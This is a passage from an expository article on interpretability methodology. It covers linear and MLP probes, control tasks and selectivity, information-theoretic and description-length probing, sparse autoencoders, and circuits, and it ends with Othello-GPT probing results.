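# When Interpretability Findings Reflect the Analyst's Concepts Rather Than the Model's

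## What probes, sparse dictionaries and circuits claim to find

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks compute internally and why they produce their outputs. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network performs well, and nobody writes down what the weights end up doing. Interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards and usually report the result in ordinary words, for example that the network represents the sentiment of a review, contains a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, or runs an algorithm that copies an earlier word.

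The researcher chooses the words that describe a finding. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that interpreters may project human understanding onto models that work with unfamiliar concepts. So when a researcher reports that a network represents a concept, it is unclear how much of that concept was in the network and how much came from the researcher's labels, example texts, tool or hypothesis. It is also unclear which tests can separate the two, and whether the network has concepts of its own for such tests to find.

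### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation, written h below, is the vector the network computes at one layer for one piece of input.

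Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on every position separately, transforms what has arrived there. Both parts add their output to the vector they received. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer number ℓ computes

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The activation at any layer is the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the picture of components that read from this shared stream and write to it. In this picture, information can stay in the stream long after a layer wrote it, even if no later layer reads it.

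Researchers once hoped that each neuron, a single number in these vectors, would stand for one concept, but many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network fits more concepts into a vector than the vector has numbers by giving each concept a direction nearly at right angles to the others. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted sums of many neurons.

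This section uses one invented example for all the methods. A company has a language model that answers customers, and the model seems to reply "Certainly" to polite requests and "OK" to the rest. A researcher wants to know whether the model represents politeness. Most of the polite requests in the company's files contain the word "please".

### A probe and its labels

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property of the researcher's choosing from a network's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version as a way to study what the middle layers of a network do. It has the form

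ŷ = softmax(Wh + b)

Here W is a table of weights with one row per class, b is a constant for each class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training the probe changes only W and b, not the network. With two classes, only the difference between the two rows of W matters, so the probe amounts to one direction in activation space and a threshold along it.

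The researcher labels two thousand requests as polite or not polite, records h for each, trains the probe on most of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe predicts the labels well, politeness is decodable from that layer. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) stresses that the score depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as the model. A flexible enough probe can learn an arbitrary labelling by itself, so researchers compare its score with its score on control tasks, where the labels are random.

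Researchers introduce their own concepts into a probe through the labels. As Sharkey and colleagues note, a probe can find only a concept that someone has already defined well enough to label, so it will not reveal unexpected ones. The probe may also detect something narrower than the labelled concept. If 90 per cent of polite requests contain "please" and 90 per cent of the others do not, a probe that detects only that word will be right 90 per cent of the time. A researcher who looks only at the score could conclude that the probe detects politeness.

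Better accuracy would not settle the matter, and Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why with very little algebra. Let T be the target concept and N a nuisance attribute, meaning a property distinct from the target but possibly correlated with it. Both take the value 0 or 1. Compare two scores:

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

In the politeness case, with α = 0.5, s₂ is 1.5 for a polite request with "please", 1 for a polite request without it, 0.5 for a rude request with "please" and 0 for a rude one without. Every polite request still ranks above every rude one, as under s₁, so no measure of how well the scores separate the two classes can distinguish s₁ from s₂. Deleting "please" from an otherwise polite request lowers s₂ but leaves s₁ unchanged. Detecting the difference requires varying the word while holding politeness fixed, which an ordinary accuracy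 test does not do.

### A sparse dictionary, its form and its names

Probing starts from a concept and looks for something in the network that matches. Sharkey and colleagues contrast this with reverse engineering, which starts by taking the network apart and asks afterwards what the parts do. The most popular tool for the taking apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activation h into a list of mostly zero strengths z, and a decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum of dictionary vectors:

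h ≈ Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training minimises, on average over a large collection of activations, the loss

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths, which penalises the SAE for using many entries at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Counting the active entries would be more direct, but the gradient of a count is zero almost everywhere, so it gives gradient-based training almost no information. Designers usually fix the length of every dictionary vector at one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without using fewer entries, by making the strengths tiny and the vectors long.

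A latent is one entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a researcher's estimate of a feature, which is a property that the model is supposed to represent as a unit. Many papers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to mistake a product of the SAE for a discovery about the model.

The researcher's concepts enter an SAE at two places, even though no one labels any text for it. The first is the form of the dictionary. The loss is based on the assumption that an activation is a sum of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Suppose the network writes one direction for "this is a request" and another, at right angles to it, for "the word *please* occurs", each with strength 1, and that the two always occur together in the training texts. A dictionary with two separate vectors rebuilds the activation perfectly and incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A dictionary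 with one merged vector also rebuilds it perfectly, but with a single strength of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41. Training therefore favours the merged vector, even if later layers of the network treat the two parts separately. The researcher chose the penalty, the texts and the size of the dictionary, which affects how fine-grained its entries are.

Latents are initially identified only by number. To name one, a researcher, or more often now a language model, reads the texts on which it is most active and writes a description. If the texts for latent 4017 are all courteous emails containing "please", then "polite request", "the word *please*" and "customer email" all fit. An automated interpretability score measures how well a language model, given the description, predicts where the latent is active. A good score shows that the description separates texts that activate the latent from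 texts that do not. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a position paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), argues that such a score does not confirm the claim usually made with it, that the latent plays the part in the model's computation that its name suggests. Similarly, a low SAE loss shows that there is a sparse way of writing the activations, but not that it is the only one. A further check is the random-network baseline, which runs the same method on a network of the same design with random weights.

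### A circuit and its hypothesis

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that, according to the researcher, carries out one behaviour. Researchers draw it as a graph, with attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention step), MLPs or latents as the nodes and the flow of information between them as the edges. They test it by intervention: they change activations during a run and see whether the output changes as predicted. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified, the effect of a set of components S on an input x is

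effect(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x; S ← h̃))

where f is the model and M is a number that measures the behaviour. The arrow means that the activations of S give way to replacement values h̃ while the rest of the computation runs on normally. The replacement may be zeros or an average, in which case the procedure is ablation. It may also come from a run on a different input, and then it is patching.

In the example, M is the probability that the reply begins with "Certainly", which is 0.8 for "Please send me the invoice". The researcher replaces one attention head's output at the last token with its output on "Send me the invoice", and the probability falls to 0.3. This is a large effect, 0.5, so the researcher concludes that the head detects politeness and passes the result to the parts of the model that determine the reply.

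But the two inputs differ in one word. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of patching from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is". This can show which components matter for the difference between "Rome" and "Paris", but nothing about what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Likewise, the invoice pair cannot distinguish the algorithm "detect politeness, then choose the reply" from "detect *please*, then choose the reply", since both would produce the same drop. To tell them apart, the researcher needs a polite request without "please" ("Could you possibly send me the invoice?") or a rude request with it, and will think to include one only after thinking of the rival algorithm.

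The analyst's concepts enter through the hypothesised algorithm and the choice of task. In choosing the task, for example, people decide that replying to polite requests is one behaviour with one mechanism behind it. Under causal abstraction, a network is said to implement an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. This makes the comparison exact, but someone still has to propose the algorithm.

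### Four claims

Suppose the researcher has all three results and writes that the model represents politeness. The sentence could mean any of the following.

1. Politeness is decodable from the model's activations.
2. The model uses politeness when it chooses a reply.
3. The model represents politeness as a unit.
4. "Politeness" is the right description of what the model represents.

Decodability is the weakest claim. Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If activations at a layer predict refusal, one may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents it there. A probe that detects the word "please" hardly needs the model's layers, because the vector for that word is in the residual stream before the first layer runs.

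Whether a model uses a property is a causal question. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, counts activations as representing a property only if the system uses the information they carry about it to perform the task. According to *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), an activation may carry information that has no effect on the output, and an activation may influence the output although a probe can decode little from it. Interventions are the natural test of use, but researchers often conclude too much from them. A change in the reply shows only that intervening at that place matters under the conditions tested. If the reply does not change, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. An intervention that alters the traces of politeness and of "please" together cannot show which of them the model was using.

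Whether the model represents politeness as a unit is a separate question. The model might have one direction for politeness, which rises with "please", "could you possibly" or an apologetic opening, and which later layers read as one quantity. Or it might have a separate direction for each phrase and nothing that joins them. A linear probe cannot distinguish these cases, because it can combine the separate directions itself. If w₁·h measures "please" and w₂·h measures "could you possibly", then (w₁ + w₂)·h measures their sum, and a probe can find the direction w₁ + w₂. Even a successful intervention along the probe's direction would leave the question open, because a model with separate directions could still use each of them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network must have a single correct division into units,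 and suggest that different divisions may serve different purposes.

The same paper distinguishes the vehicle of a representation (the direction, neuron or pattern inside the network) from its content (what it is about), and the fourth claim depends on this distinction. "Feature" can mean either. An analyst can find a vehicle, show that it functions as a unit in the model, and still be wrong about its content. Philosophers ask what makes a representation about cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. For the invented model, the question is what makes a direction represent politeness rather than the word "please".

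When the direction is active on the message "Please stop wasting my time and send the invoice", the model has made a mistake if the direction represents politeness, but not if it represents the word "please". Harding requires that a representation can in principle misrepresent in this way. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects that requirement, on the ground that misrepresentation by itself explains nothing and so need not figure in a test for representation. Even if that is right, different cases still count as errors under the two descriptions, and a researcher has to look at those cases to choose between them.

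Until then, the evidence fits both descriptions. An explanation is identifiable when the evidence and the stated assumptions single it out from its rivals. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the lack of this with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. A rude message containing "please" is a similar test, but it can only distinguish between the two descriptions the researcher has thought of. The direction might instead follow a third distinction that is model-native, meaning that the network draws and uses it but people have no word for it.

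## Control tasks and the selectivity of probes

When a probe predicts labels well, this may be partly because of what the probe itself learned rather than what the network represents. A classifier with enough parameters can fit labels unrelated to how the network organises its activations, as long as it can tell the inputs apart.

Part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, illustrates this. Suppose the activation for each word contains a vector identifying that word, and these vectors all have length one and are at right angles to each other. A linear probe can then learn any assignment of tags to words by setting each tag's row of W to the sum of the vectors for the words with that tag. Each word then scores 1 for its own tag and 0 for every other. The mapping from words to tags is stored entirely in W, since the network supplies only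 the word's identity.

English has far more words than an activation has numbers, so real word vectors overlap and a linear probe using this trick makes mistakes. A probe with a large hidden layer makes fewer. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

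### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang measure this ability with control tasks, which have the same inputs and possible outputs as the real task but random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they construct the control task in four steps.

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word, drawing common tags more often so that the control tags are about as frequent as the real ones.
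3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on these labels and test it on sentences it has not seen.

Take a language with only three words, "people", "fish" and "bite", and suppose the random draw gives "people" the tag adverb, "fish" the tag determiner and "bite" the tag noun. Two sentences then have these labels:

| Sentence | Real tags | Control tags |
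|---|---|---|
| people fish | noun, verb | adverb, determiner |
| fish bite people | noun, verb, noun | determiner, noun, adverb |

The real tag of "fish" changes with the sentence, but its control tag does not. A probe that has memorised the control tags of three words will label the new sentence "people bite fish" correctly, without any information about grammar. On the real task, a probe that memorises one tag per word must mislabel "fish" in one of the two sentences above.

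A probe cannot memorise the tag of a word that was absent from the training sentences, so its best option is to guess the most common tag. If 3 per cent of the words in the test are new and the most common tag is right for 13 per cent of those, a probe that has memorised every training word scores 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or about 97.4 per cent.

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

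High selectivity means that the probe does well on the real labels although probes of its kind are poor at learning arbitrary ones. Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency edge prediction, in which the probe must find the word that each word grammatically depends on. They randomly assigned each distinct word a rule that makes it always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word.

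### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that has two layers of recurrent units, which read the sentence word by word, on top of a layer that encodes each word without its context. They trained the probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-annotated English text. Besides the linear probe, they used multi-layer perceptrons. The one-layer version computes

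ŷ = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

where g replaces negative numbers with zero. By default, its hidden layer W₁h had 1,000 units. On the first of the two recurrent layers, the part-of-speech results in per cent were:

| Probe | Setting | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One-layer MLP | default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | 40% dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
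| One-layer MLP | 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear | rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One-layer MLP | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With default settings, the two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the MLP is almost as accurate on random tags as on real ones. Its 0.1-point advantage over the linear probe on the real tags could easily come from its greater capacity. The linear probe can also memorise, since it gets 71.2 per cent of the random tags right.

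Dropout was the usual way to keep probes simple. It switches off a random share of the probe's inputs and hidden units at each training step, which discourages the probe from relying on quirks of individual training examples. But it did not make the MLP probes selective, and selectivity fell from 4.2 to 3.4 for those with two hidden layers. Dropout helps close the gap between training and test scores, but a probe that has memorised the tag of "fish" has no such gap, because that tag is still correct in every new sentence.

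Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better, lowering the one-layer MLP's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 on the control task. Ten units are enough to encode a short rule that covers thousands of words, but mostly too few to encode a long list of unrelated assignments. Training on fewer sentences and using the right amount of weight decay (a penalty on large probe weights) also raised selectivity for part of speech.

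On dependency edge prediction, the bilinear probe, the counterpart of the linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's running text gives 16.7, which is the value with dropout.) The one-layer MLP scored 92.3 and 93.0, a selectivity of −0.7. After the probes were tuned for selectivity, an MLP was still the most accurate, with the two-layer version scoring 92.8 against 91.0 for the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang therefore acknowledge that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure, and that a researcher might reasonably prefer the less selective MLP.

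Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's two recurrent layers. Earlier studies had found slightly better part-of-speech accuracy on the first layer than on the second. The linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2 against 96.6), but it was less selective there (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer because that layer is closer to the raw words, and that probes use word identity to predict part of speech. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy is not evidence that it represents grammar better. They offer this as an alternative hypothesis, and it does not clearly extend to dependency edges, where the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2).

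### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the question behind control tasks. If a probe is supposed to find out how much information activations contain about a label, they argue, then the quantity to estimate is the mutual information between the two. Write X for the sentence, A for its activations and Y for the label. Then

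I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the activations, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing them.

By a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, no computation on X can add information about Y. The network computes A from X, so A cannot contain more information about the label than the sentence does. It does not contain less either, if different sentences always produce different activations. This is a mild assumption for long vectors of real numbers. Some function g can then recover the sentence from the activations, and applying the inequality twice gives

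I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; A) ≥ I(Y; g(A)) = I(Y; X)

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about part of speech, or politeness, as the text does. Establishing this doesn't require a probe, and it also holds for an untrained network that gives different sentences different activations.

It also follows that the most accurate probe is the best one, however large it is. A probe's average loss in bits is H(Y | A) plus a penalty for the probe's own errors, so a more accurate probe gives a closer estimate of H(Y | A). On this view, Hewitt and Liang draw a false distinction between a probe that learns the task and activations that encode it.

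Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. Each word, such as "fish", has the same tag in every context, so a probe can solve the task perfectly by memorising the tags. A probe can therefore gain selectivity by being bad at memorising, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang had reported that MLP probes often mistook singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, for plurals. They suspected that the MLP was combining two clues, "proper noun" and "ends in -s", into a distinction that the network did not represent. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP makes fewer errors overall, so a researcher who prefers the linear probe will misread the activations more often.

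This reply does not quite address Hewitt and Liang's concern about where the distinction between singular and plural names came from, because overall accuracy is irrelevant to that question.

Instead of using control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues compared activations from multilingual BERT, an early transformer, with vectors from fastText, which gives each word the same vector regardless of context. For English part of speech, the entropy of the labels, H(Y), was 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the best probe on fastText left 0.39, so context added 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of H(Y). BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. The estimated gain in Turkish was −0.13 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, so this estimate shows how far real probes are from the perfect ones in the theorem. Overall, most of what a part-of-speech probe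 predicts is predictable from the word alone. For dependency labels, the gain was positive in every language but never much above 12 per cent.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the choice that Hewitt and Liang posed. They rearrange the same terms:

probe loss = H(Y) − I(Y; A) + (the probe's own error)

A low loss can come from either a large I(Y; A) or a small error. Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that selectivity, measured in bits, is nearly equivalent to the gain that Pimentel and colleagues compute. Their support is too weak for this conclusion. Over more than 10,000 probe configurations, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They note that accuracy and loss correlate about as strongly in the same experiments, but all of these correlations are weak. The derivation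 also treats the control labels as independent of the activations. The two are related in Hewitt and Liang's task, because a word's control tag depends only on the word, and the activations identify the word.

The theorem is sound, and it rules out interpreting probe results as evidence that a network has added information to its activations that the text lacked. But few researchers use probes to look for added information. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original for a reader with unlimited computing power, but an ordinary reader without the key can understand only the original. Pimentel and colleagues accept this point and conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, which they say nobody had yet defined rigorously.

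### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure of roughly that kind. In their setup, Alice has a set of activations with their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is zero if p is 1 and one if p is ½. But Bob does not have the probe at the start, so the bits needed to get it to him must count too.

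In their online code, Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design and training procedure and build it up together. Alice divides the n labels into blocks that end at positions t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. She sends the first block without any probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the second block, retrain on the first two blocks to encode the third, and so on. The total length is

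L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(y from tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | h from tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1, y stands for the labels, h for the activations and θᵢ for the weights of the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples.

Suppose we send the labels for the 2,000 requests in the politeness example in blocks ending at 100, 500 and 2,000. The first 100 labels take 100 bits. If the probe trained on them typically gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, the next 400 take about 129 bits. If the probe trained on 500 reaches 0.95, the last 1,500 take about 111. The total is about 340 bits, compared with 2,000 without a probe. For a property on which probes trained on the same numbers of examples reach only 0.55 and 0.7, the total is about 1,217 bits, even if a probe trained on all 2,000 examples would be just as accurate as before. So the code length depends on both how quickly a probe learns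 the property and how accurate it eventually becomes.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with one of Hewitt and Liang's low-selectivity probes, a two-layer MLP with 1,000 units per layer. On ELMo's context-free bottom layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent), but the code for the random tags was much longer (302 kilobits against 173). Of the ten probe designs they tried on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave shorter codes for the real tags.

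A second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights directly and prunes unneeded units during training. When the probe was trained on the first recurrent layer, this left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to find a suitably small probe by hand, whereas this method produces a small probe through training.

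The two approaches rank ELMo's layers differently, however. The online code for the real tags was 96 kilobits on the first recurrent layer and 115 on the second, so by description length part of speech is easier to extract from the first, whereas selectivity was higher on the second. The rankings differ because random tags are also much easier to learn from the first layer, where the control code was 515 kilobits, compared with 717 on the second. Subtracting the real-tag code from the control code reproduces Hewitt and Liang's ranking. Whether to subtract depends on what the researcher wants to know. The first layer is better if word identity is a legitimate route to part of speech, but the second may be better if the aim is to find grammar beyond word identity.

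Description length therefore measures effort better than accuracy does, but it measures the probe's effort. Information that a probe can extract easily may not be easy for the network's later layers to extract.

### What a control score measures

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as learnable only by the probe itself, but Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found an exception in *Probing via Prompting*. They trained a prefix of up to 200 artificial input vectors, placed before the text, so that GPT-2, a small transformer, would itself output the part of speech, instead of training a classifier on its activations. This method reached 94.28 per cent on the real task. On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, it did barely better than always guessing the most common tag, so they judged that the prefix learns little by itself and is highly selective.

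The control task led to the opposite conclusion. The prefix scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, higher than an MLP probe (69.58) or a linear probe (48.75), which made it the least selective of the three. Li and colleagues then ran the control task on the random-weight copy of the network, and all three methods scored lower, with the prefix falling to 7.66 per cent. They argue that control accuracy should not depend on the network if it comes from the probe alone.

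A probe can learn a control task's random tags only if it can recognise the words, and some activations make this easier than others. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers relies on this difference, since they used the same probe design on each layer and only the activations differed. A control score therefore reflects both the probe's capacity and how easily it can read word identity from the activations.

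This does not show that the prefix is a low-capacity probe. A prefix works through every layer of GPT-2, so it can use the network's computation to learn an arbitrary task, whereas a network with random weights has little computation that the prefix can use. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but do not settle the question.

Zero is not a natural threshold for selectivity, because word identity affects the score so strongly. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed two sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout training. For two of their twelve properties, the length of a word's dependency link and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, selectivity was negative at all 19 snapshots. Both properties depend more on the sentence than on the word, so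 the random labels, which depend only on the word, were easier to learn. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, which suggests that the activations contained some information about these properties.

The reverse happened with properties of word sequences. Wang and colleagues made sure that no sequence in the test set had occurred in training, so memorising was useless. The control probes did worse than a constant guess, and selectivity came out higher than the score on the real task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, omits control tasks because all its test words are new to the probe, so memorised answers cannot help. A probe could still use a general shortcut such as word length, since longer words tend to contain more of any given letter.

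### Controls in current research

In their survey, Barez and colleagues list control-task baselines first among the standards they recommend for probing studies. Without such a baseline, a probe's high score can be mistaken for a success. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained MLP probes to predict an object's colour from the activations of six models. On one Llama model, the right colour was among the probe's ten best guesses 82.4 per cent of the time, but the control probe scored 88.2 per cent. The results for the other five models were similar. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by learning which answers were common.

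The original control task suits properties of single words. *Probing Classifiers* says it is less clear how to apply the method to whole sentences, where there is no list of recurring items to memorise. Researchers now adapt the control to test for whichever shortcut they suspect. *Refit the Probe* (2026) probes small networks that track a changing state, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Its control swaps whole label sequences between inputs, which preserves any relationship between label and position. The control probes did no better than a guess based on position alone, while the real probes were almost perfect on most tasks.

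*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) shows in detail how such a control works. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Mehrafarin and Konstas took the activation at each step and patched it into a run where the same model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the patched run produced the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. They did this for 25 tasks with two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and trained a linear probe for each task to predict the label.

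They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random activation that recovers the answer above a random one that does not, where 0.5 is chance. On held-out questions, the average was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. But activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score above chance by detecting only the position and predicting its usual success rate.

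Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built two controls based on position. The origin control gives all activations at one position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang did with all occurrences of a word. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position. This keeps each position's success rate the same, but the labels no longer match the questions, so a control probe can learn only the success rate of each position.

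Mean selectivity against the within-position control was 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. It was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task, ranging from 0.042 for Qwen on causal judgement to 0.401 for Qwen on geometric shapes. The control probes averaged only 0.552 for LLaMA and 0.532 for Qwen, so position explains little of the result.

The probe could also be using other shortcuts, such as how easy the question is. An easy question probably has more recovering activations at every position. A probe that detected only how easy the question was would therefore beat the within-position control, because shuffling breaks the link between question and label for the control probe but not for the real one. Shuffling labels within each question, or scoring the probe separately on each question's activations, could exclude this shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas designed their controls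 to exclude position, so their selectivities are evidence only against the use of position.

### Selective for the wrong property

Difficulty in the last example is a nuisance attribute. A control task with random labels cannot detect nuisance attributes, because they are related to the real labels and the task measures only how well a probe learns the random ones.

In the politeness example, a probe that detects only the word "please" is right for 90 per cent of requests. For the control task, a researcher labels each request by coin toss and tests the probe on new requests, where its accuracy is at chance, 50 per cent, so its selectivity is 40 points. A probe that detected politeness but was wrong for 10 per cent of requests would have the same selectivity. Description length does not distinguish the two probes either, and may even favour the one that detects "please", because a probe can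 learn to detect a single word from very few examples.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) uses synthetic text to demonstrate the problem, which let its researchers ensure that the activations did not contain the concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the feature that the network did represent, the probe scored about 50 per cent, as it should. As they strengthened the correlation, the probe's accuracy rose, although the concept was still absent. The probe succeeded by reading the other feature, not because it had excess capacity. So Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property. They warn in their own survey that a probe may succeed by detecting something correlated with the property.

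Some studies add a control for the text itself. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with shuffled labels and with a classifier that sees only short letter sequences from the text. That classifier would easily detect "please". If it matched the probe, the researcher would have no reason to think the model represents anything more than the word. If it did worse, the probe must be using something that is hard to detect from letter sequences, though that could still be a subtler nuisance attribute, such as the topic of the request. The comparison is informative only because the text classifier is weak, since by Pimentel and colleagues' argument a perfect one would match any probe.

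A less expressive probe does not solve this problem, since even the simplest probe can detect "please". It does reduce the separate risk that the probe computes the property itself. Alignment maps carry a similar risk, since Barez and colleagues note that a complex enough map can match even a random network to a chosen algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter for a concept, and testing those hypotheses by intervention.

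## Whether the model uses the concept in the researcher's terms

An intervention can show that a network uses some information, but the researcher still has to describe that information, and several descriptions may fit. Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, is a good case for studying this. The moves determine the contents of every square, so the correct labels are known, but which terms the network uses is still an open question.

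### Black and white, or mine and yours

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was a token for one of the 60 playable squares. The network received neither the rules nor the board, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. It had not simply memorised games, since the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the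 four possible opening moves.

To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4 per cent of squares at every layer, while the best MLP probe misclassified only 1.7 per cent. They concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The accuracies in per cent, with layers numbered from 0, were:

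| Layer | Linear probe, random network | Linear probe, colours | MLP probe, colours | Linear probe, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 35.1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 33.9 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 35.5 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 34.8 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 34.7 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 34.4 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 34.5 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

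With the new labels, a linear probe did better than the MLP did with the old ones. The random-network column is less informative than it looks, because a probe that always answered "empty" would be right 53 per cent of the time in Li and colleagues' data. Their linear probes reached 71 to 73 per cent on a random network.

The colour of a disc depends on who owns it and whose turn it is:

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour |
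|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black |
| Black | yours | white |
| White | mine | white |
| White | yours | black |

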